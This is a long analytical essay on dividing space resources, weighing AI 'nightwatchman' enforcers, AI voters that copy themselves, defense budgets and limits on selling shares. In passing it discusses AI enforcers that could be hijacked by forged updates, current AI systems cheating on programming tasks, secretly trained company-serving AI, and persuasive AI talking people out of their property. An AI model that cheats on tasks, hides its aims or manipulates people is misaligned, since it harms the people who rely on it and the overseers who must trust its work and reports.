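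These figures are based on the assumption that failures are independent. If all the watchmen were identical, a single bug could turn them all against the settlers or let every settlement escape control. Forethought suggests giving them different designs to enforce the same rules, but concedes that more designs would raise the chance that at least one was flawed.

Suppose each design has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. If every settlement uses the same design, there is a 1 percent chance that all the watchmen fail. If ten designs are each used in a tenth of the settlements, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6 percent, but a flaw would probably affect only a tenth of the settlements. Variety is therefore better against theft or tyranny, but worse against vacuum decay, because one failure could destroy everyone.

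Putting three designs on every ship and requiring two to agree before acting could help with both problems, for the same reason that dividing control among an owner's guards does. But if the designers all relied on the same AI systems, their designs might be less independent than they looked.

#### Permanent rules

Another objection is that the first version of the code might be bad and last forever. Forethought agrees that this is a serious danger, and says it is glad that no past government could make its laws permanent. A long code that was hard to change could prevent moral and social progress. A very short one would leave loopholes, and someone might rewrite an easily changed one for their own benefit.

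It replies that people should choose the final code only after careful reflection, and that the alternatives would restrict them more. Under one alternative, a wise AI could make every important decision in each star system. Under another, a single kind of life could fill the universe. The proposal may therefore be close to the least permanent arrangement that would prevent a disaster. Accepting that much permanence is reasonable if the disasters are likely enough, but the argument is weaker for someone who thinks that vacuum decay is impossible and that defenders will easily hold their own stars.

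Goldstein and Salib doubt a well-known argument that AI could make a society's values permanent, partly because the argument assumes one institution with unchallenged military and economic power. The nightwatchmen would be designed to have unchallenged military power in every settlement. Anyone reassured by how unlikely such an institution seems should therefore be more worried about a plan to build one.

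Updates could correct mistakes, but they would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. Two groups might each claim to be the legitimate authority, and distant watchmen would have to decide which to obey. A thief who learned to forge an update could control every watchman that received it. Forethought expects that updates about new dangers won't be needed, because scientists will probably have found the important ones before the ships leave. It also notes that messages will eventually be unable to reach the most distant settlements.

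#### Surveillance

A watchman would have to detect attempts to build superweapons, launch ships or weaken its own control. Forethought thinks it might have to monitor every large industrial site in a star system, and accepts that this would make the future less valuable for some people.

It replies that the watchman could ignore everything except a few very serious harms, and watch some of those less closely than others. A few people evading galactic taxes wouldn't endanger the universe, but the checks against vacuum decay would have to be extremely strict. Surveillance might also be temporary. If most people live after the galaxies have lost contact, only a small fraction would ever live under it.

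The last reply doesn't help everyone, because settlers in the Milky Way and Andromeda will never lose contact with one another. If the watchmen had to wait until neighbors could no longer affect each other, the watchmen in our part of the universe could never switch off. Forethought also admits that switching them off would end the protection against large-scale suffering.

It says that no government today should have this kind of power, because tools built to find terrorists can also find dissidents. The proposal therefore depends on AI systems that people can prove will enforce only the narrow code. If such strong guarantees are impossible, Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan.

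A recipient should set the same condition, and should also ask whom the proof must convince. A proof that satisfies the builders doesn't protect a small holder who can't check it or must rely on the builders' AI to explain it. Each recipient would need experts and AI systems it trusts, and access to the factory where the builders install the watchmen.

### Who writes the rules

With a working nightwatchman, parties would have less reason to want more ships than their neighbors and more reason to want influence over its code. The code would determine who owned each galaxy, what counted as an attack and who could vote on changes, so a party that controlled it could take a neighbor's stars without fighting.

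The contest would start before anyone left Earth. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* reports the *AI 2040* supplement's concern that if people expect bargaining power to decide how space is divided, they will spend the period of rapid AI progress competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The same could happen if they expected bargaining power to decide the watchmen's rules.

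What happens when negotiations fail may matter as much as the final code. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* points out that war is the last resort in international politics today, so banning it would require some other last resort. On Earth, the default could be that everyone keeps the property they already had, but unclaimed galaxies need a default that somebody has to choose. If they stay unclaimed until everyone agrees, any party can hold up the rest. If they go to whoever arrives first, the party with the fastest ships has no reason to agree to anything else.

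Goldstein and Salib warn that AI voters could reproduce so easily that they would break a democratic system. If a faction with 1 percent of the votes doubled its numbers every month and nobody else grew, it would have a majority in about seven months. Others would have to copy themselves just as fast to keep their influence, so a population race would replace the arms race. Fixing each party's votes at the start would prevent this, but it would also make the first distribution of power permanent.

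Small holders should still care more about votes than about a generous first offer. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite promises to share its wealth with the poor while a revolution seems possible. The poor don't believe the promise, because the elite could break it once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote is more convincing, because it is hard to take back. Recipients of space resources may likewise have the most leverage before the ships leave, when the larger powers still need their consent. They should use it to get a say in the rules that others can't later take away.

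Temporary rules could make it easier to agree in the meantime. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* recommends that major new institutions end unless their members renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the American-led organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped to persuade other countries to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. An expiry date would suit an arms treaty or a protector in the Solar System, because the members could meet again to renew it. It would be dangerous for watchmen on distant ships, because the date might pass before news of a renewal reached them.

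Each recipient could have a veto over any update to those watchmen that reduced its own holdings or its right to vote. All recipients could have this veto at once, and nobody could then use an update to take someone else's stars. New prohibitions would need less than unanimous support, because otherwise a single recipient could block a ban on a newly discovered weapon. But a majority could then harm one recipient by banning something that only it does, such as living in moving habitats that protect it from attack. To prevent this, the founders would have to list in advance the means of defense that no later vote could prohibit.

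## Set the security budget in a division of space resources

The forces that uphold rules and votes may take a lot of resources, even though the rules and votes themselves take few. A proposal for dividing space therefore needs a security budget, which states how much of the endowment goes to defense and who controls that share. The example below works out such a budget for an invented division.

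### One division from start to finish

Every input is an assumption. Nobody has measured *k* or *f* for a war in space, and round shares keep the arithmetic simple.

| Input | Assumed value | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 8 billion people | About today's population, with no births and no shares for AI systems |
| Their total share | 1% of the endowment, in equal parts | Illustrative |
| Largest rival | One faction with 10% | Illustrative, and nobody joins it |
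| Defense ratio, *k* | 10⁻⁶ | Very favorable to the defender |
| Deliverable fraction, *f* | 1 | As favorable to the attacker as possible |
| Spending on defense | Everything | An upper limit, since people want other things too |

With Ord's figure of 10²¹ stars, each person gets 1.25 billion stars and the rival has 10²⁰. A defender needs *k* × *f* times the rival's holdings, so a person alone is safe only if *k* × *f* is at most 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹. The assumed value is 80,000 times that limit. At the assumed value, each person would need 10¹⁴ stars, and giving that many to all eight billion people would take 800 times the whole endowment.

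If they pool their resources, the group has 10¹⁹ stars and is safe with *k* × *f* as high as 0.1. One force of 10¹⁴ stars protects everybody and uses a ten-millionth of the endowment. The two answers differ by a factor of eight billion because people who defend themselves separately each need a force of that size.

If a *k* of 10⁻⁶ gave only even odds of holding out, a 99 percent chance would take about a hundred times as much under the contest formula. The pooled force would then still need only a hundred-thousandth of the endowment.

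The rival's 10 percent could be too low. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space. Having most of the launch capacity isn't the same as owning most of the resources, and rivals could fight back by jamming, hacking or striking launch sites. But if one party turned such a lead into 99 percent of all resources, the pooled group would be safe only with *k* × *f* below about 0.01. In the satellite comparison, *k* was between 0.04 and 0.19 even for cheap, replaceable Starlink satellites, so the group could easily lose a war in the Solar System.

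### When help comes too late

The pooled figure is based on a single force defending every member, which works only if the force can reach any of them before an attack is over. If it can't, every site needs its own garrison, and each garrison must be strong enough to withstand the whole attack because the rival can choose where to strike. With one site per person, the resources needed for defense go back to 800 times the endowment.

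The table gives the cost for other assumptions, as a part or multiple of everything the group owns. Anything above 100 percent is unaffordable.

| *k* | *f* | One pooled force | 1,000 separate sites | 1 million separate sites | 8 billion separate sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100% | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 8 billion times |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1% | 10 times | 10,000 times | 80 million times |
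| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.001% | 1% | 10 times | 80,000 times |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | Under 0.001% | 0.001% | 1% | 80 times |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 0.001% | 8% |

A tenfold change in *k*, in *f* or in the number of sites changes the resources needed for defense tenfold, so which matters most depends on how much each could plausibly vary. The shares that negotiators are likely to argue about can't vary much. Raising the group's share from 1 to 90 percent gives it 90 times the resources to spend on defense, and a coalition of everyone else would be only about ten times as strong as the assumed rival. *k* is much less certain, since the energy estimates for stopping a single missile differed by a factor of more than ten million.

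The number of sites that have to hold out alone matters most, and it's also the input that the group has most control over. It could be anything from one to 10¹⁹, if the group wanted to guard every star separately. Eight billion people could live in 1,000 fortified regions of eight million each, with the people in each region close enough together for help to arrive. With *k* at 10⁻⁶, they would spend 1 percent of their holdings on defense. But most of their stars would then have little protection, so this budget would keep people alive without securing their holdings. Whoever proposes a division has to specify whether it promises survival or secure holdings before anyone can count the sites.

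Distance could protect the people who want to live apart, because it can make *f* tiny. The rival's 10 percent comes to about 2 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. If only one of those galaxies could strike a given target in time, *f* is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a person alone is safe with *k* as high as 0.025, which seems far more achievable than 10⁻¹¹. However, a patient rival could time its launches so that weapons from many galaxies arrived together. Also, 1 percent of the endowment is only one galaxy for every 40 people, so each person would have 39 close neighbors and would again need *k* to be about 0.025 to withstand them all at once.

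#### How bad is a weak garrison?

The figure of 800 endowments is a very demanding standard because it requires every person to be able to defeat an all-out attack. A person who spends all 1.25 billion stars on defense can still withstand an attack using one eighty-thousandth of the rival's resources. If the rival lost that much each time it overran someone, it would run out after 80,000 people. Each person's chance of being among them would be 1 in 100,000, well within the 99 percent standard suggested earlier. The rival would also lose a million stars for every star it captured, so only hatred or fear would make the war worthwhile.

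This is a point in favor of small holders, but it depends on the attacker's losses. A huge force usually beats a tiny one without losing much, and a laser that has destroyed one target can fire at the next. If the rival lost less than a hundred-thousandth of that amount in each battle, it could take all eight billion shares. Anyone relying on weak garrisons therefore needs to know how much an attacker loses when it wins, which is a different number from *k*.

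### Larger shares, caps or guaranteed protection

#### Larger shares

Giving people more is the weakest remedy here. If the eight billion got 90 percent of the endowment and the rival kept its 10 percent, then with *k* at 10⁻⁶ and *f* at 1, the 90 percent would be enough for only nine million people to defend themselves alone. Split among eight billion, it would give each person about 1/900 of what they need.

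Larger shares also go to people who might misuse them. UmamiCuboid, a commenter on *AI 2040*, doubts that it is wise to give large parts of the universe to religious and secular fanatics. Other commenters answered that universal rules against slavery and torture would limit the damage, and that live-and-let-live agreements have worked better than religious wars. But someone has to enforce those rules, and a larger share gives every recipient more resources to resist enforcement.

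#### Caps on the largest holdings

A cap changes the other side of the ratio by limiting the largest holding. A person alone is safe if nobody holds more than 1/(*k* × *f*) times as much as they do. If *k* × *f* is 10⁻⁶, one holder can be a million times as rich as another, so a safe division doesn't have to be equal. The cap would still require breaking the rival's 10 percent into 80,000 independent pieces.

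The pieces would have to stay independent. If ten of them joined forces, the smallest holders would have only a tenth of what they needed, and the owners might hide an alliance behind leases, loans or shared AI systems. A cap also requires the consent of whoever is ahead, or enough force to impose it without their consent. A cap is easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will be ahead. Forethought lists delaying decisions about space governance as one way to keep options open. An early cap is compatible with this, because people can forbid anyone to take a large part of the Solar System while they put off deciding who owns the galaxies.

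#### Guaranteed protection

A guarantee can come from one pooled force, which needs few resources where help arrives in time, or from a local protector at every settlement, such as the nightwatchman. Local protectors need fewer resources than 800 endowments would, because each one only has to be stronger than the settlement it watches.

Suppose a protector needs 1 percent of the resources in its settlement. The total security budget is then 1 percent of the endowment, however many settlements there are. If every owner contributes the same percentage, the rival contributes ten times as much as the eight billion people together. That seems fair, since its holdings create most of the need for protection.

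The guarantee has to cover almost all of the rival's holdings. If the rival kept even a ten-thousandth of them free of protectors, it could use that share to attack. Giving each of the eight billion people a garrison against that share would take eight times what the group owns.

Members also have to trust the pooled force that protects them, which in the worked example has 80,000 times the resources of any one member. The budget therefore has to specify who can inspect the force and who can command it.

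Under these assumptions, it would be wrong to use the next star to enlarge shares. Early caps in the Solar System, pooled forces where help can arrive, and local protectors elsewhere would together make small holders much safer for the same resources. The case for protectors depends on whether anyone can build a trustworthy one. If nobody can, a strict cap is the better choice, even though the largest holders will resist it.

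### How resale can undo a safe division

A division that is safe on the first day can become unsafe through voluntary sales. If the whole endowment is split equally among eight billion people and *k* × *f* is 10⁻⁶, everyone is safe from any single holder until somebody owns a million shares. A buyer can reach that total by persuading one person in 8,000 to sell. The buyer and sellers may all be happy with the sales, but the other owners, who had no say in them, can no longer defend themselves alone.

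In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, by AI Futures Project, people receive claims to space and can exchange them for assets on Earth, so some people buy other people's galaxies. Wealth from before advanced AI therefore permanently shapes who owns the cosmos. The epilogue presents a permanent underclass, rich by today's standards, as a tolerable downside.

One published objection to the epilogue is that this inequality is a matter of life and death. Energy lets a mind keep running, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as someone with one. The objection includes a comparison of the plan to privatization in Russia after the Soviet Union, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control within a decade.

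The proposed remedy is to forbid people to sell their shares, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. The law already treats organs and most pension rights this way. Such a ban would block trades that both sides want, which its supporters accept. For security alone, the ban is stricter than necessary, because a limit on how many shares anyone can control would stop the dangerous trades and allow most others. Since nobody knows *k*, the limit should be far below the calculated million, perhaps a thousand.

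UmamiCuboid doubts that many people would sell, because equal claims would flood the market with assets so valuable that all the money on Earth might buy out only a small minority. This is a good reply to the fear that almost everyone will end up with nothing. It's much less reassuring about safety, because one seller in 8,000 is a very small minority. Someone who wants a traditional life on Earth may also place almost no value on a distant galaxy and sell it for very little.

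Another remedy is to hand out the resources in stages. The supplement to *AI 2040* suggests giving out 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century and 10 percent in a millennium. The proposal in the objection is to allocate everything within 1,000 light-years first and leave each later shell to a future competition or vote. A reserve of unallocated galaxies is useful for security because people could correct a bad estimate of *k* before the next round. But starting with the nearest shell would put every recipient inside the Milky Way, at the distances where defenders have the least advantage, and leave hundreds of people sharing each star. Like votes, later rounds would need protection from people who copy themselves, for example by counting all of a person's copies as one person.

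Holdings can become concentrated without anyone selling a share. *Dos Capital* lists what must be true for inequality to grow without bound and for careful investors to end up owning galaxies. Among other things, AI and robots must replace all labor, larger fortunes must earn higher returns, governments must redistribute little, and everyone must respect property claims of any size forever. If two fortunes started out equal and one grew 1 percent a year faster, it would be a million times as large as the other after about 1,400 years.

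Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic. They point out that Marx also predicted falling wages and increasing concentration of wealth, but wages today are far higher than in his time and inequality is lower. They credit the liberal institutions of the early industrial countries for this. The comparison is weaker if AI replaces all labor, because employers in Marx's time needed workers, and workers could strike. Without that leverage, the limit on holdings has to be in the rules from the beginning.

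### Whether property claims would survive at all

All of this assumes that a claim to a galaxy would have some force, but present law gives little support for that. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as their territory. Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, suggests that private settlements may fit existing international law more easily than public ones. He also reports a White House proclamation of November 2026 that declares the solar system open to development and permanent settlement by American citizens, though neither the proclamation nor the treaty gives anyone title to a star.

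The essay that doubted whether property rights would outlast powerful AI argues, more fundamentally, that owners keep their property because they, or a government, have the power to defend it. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. A superintelligence would have more power than any government, so it could ignore the records of who owns what. Several superintelligences might respect one another's property to avoid war, but they would have no reason to extend this to humans. Even an AI that respected contracts could persuade people to sign everything away. And a benevolent AI might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over.

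A reply to the essay accepts that nobody gets anything if AI turns out hostile. It argues that a well-behaved AI would probably follow its developer's written specification, which would require it to serve its users and obey the law. An executive who wanted to rewrite the specification for personal gain would have to get past the company's safety staff, its shareholders and the government. The people in charge would mostly be rich, and few would have time to design a new economy during the transition. The reply therefore suggests, as one possibility among many, that money and ownership might carry over. Critics answer that today's systems already cheat on programming tasks despite such specifications, and that a whole company might secretly train an AI to serve the company's interests.

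Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten describes a gentler way for property to lose its meaning. Well-aligned superintelligences might rule like benevolent gods and even out inequalities, perhaps after letting the wealthy enjoy their status for a generation or two.

The reply makes it plausible that ownership could survive, but only because whoever controls the AI wants it to. The essay is right that a claim is worth no more than the force behind it. If claims are no longer enforced, a person who owns a million stars on paper is no safer than a person who owns one. Doubts about property are therefore a reason to put less of the budget into larger shares and more into checking the AI systems that will enforce claims, before the division takes effect. A limit on sales also helps, since it would void contracts that a persuasive AI might get people to sign.

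### Checking an estimate

Any of these signs suggests that a security budget has gone wrong:

- It states the need as a number of stars, with no mention of what the largest rival or coalition holds.
- It pays for one force and relies on that force at sites it can't reach in time.
- It takes *k* from a war between galaxies and applies it to neighbors around the same star or in the same galaxy.
- It assumes that people spend everything on defense. If they spend 1 percent, the values of *k* × *f* they can withstand are a hundred times lower.
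- It uses the holdings on the first day, although the rules allow sales, mergers or unequal growth.
- It recommends more resources against a danger, such as vacuum decay or disloyal guards, that more resources don't reduce.
- It reports a single figure, when a tenfold error in *k* would turn an affordable defense into an impossible one.

Some findings would change the verdict on the division in the example:

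- **Saturation is cheap.** If a tenth of a star's resources could protect one site against an attacker of any size, each person could guard every star they own for a tenth of their holdings. A fixed share would then be enough.
- **Distant forces can't combine.** If *f* stays near 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and *k* is below 0.025, people in separate galaxies don't need a pooled force against the rival.
- **Winning is expensive for attackers.** If an attacker loses about as much as the garrison could have withstood, even weak garrisons make most people safe.
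- **Attack is cheaper than it looks.** If *k* × *f* is above 0.1, the group loses even when it pools everything, and only a larger group, a cap or a protector that restrains the rival at home can help.
- **Nobody can verify a protector.** The cheapest design then becomes the most dangerous one, and the case for strict caps gets stronger.
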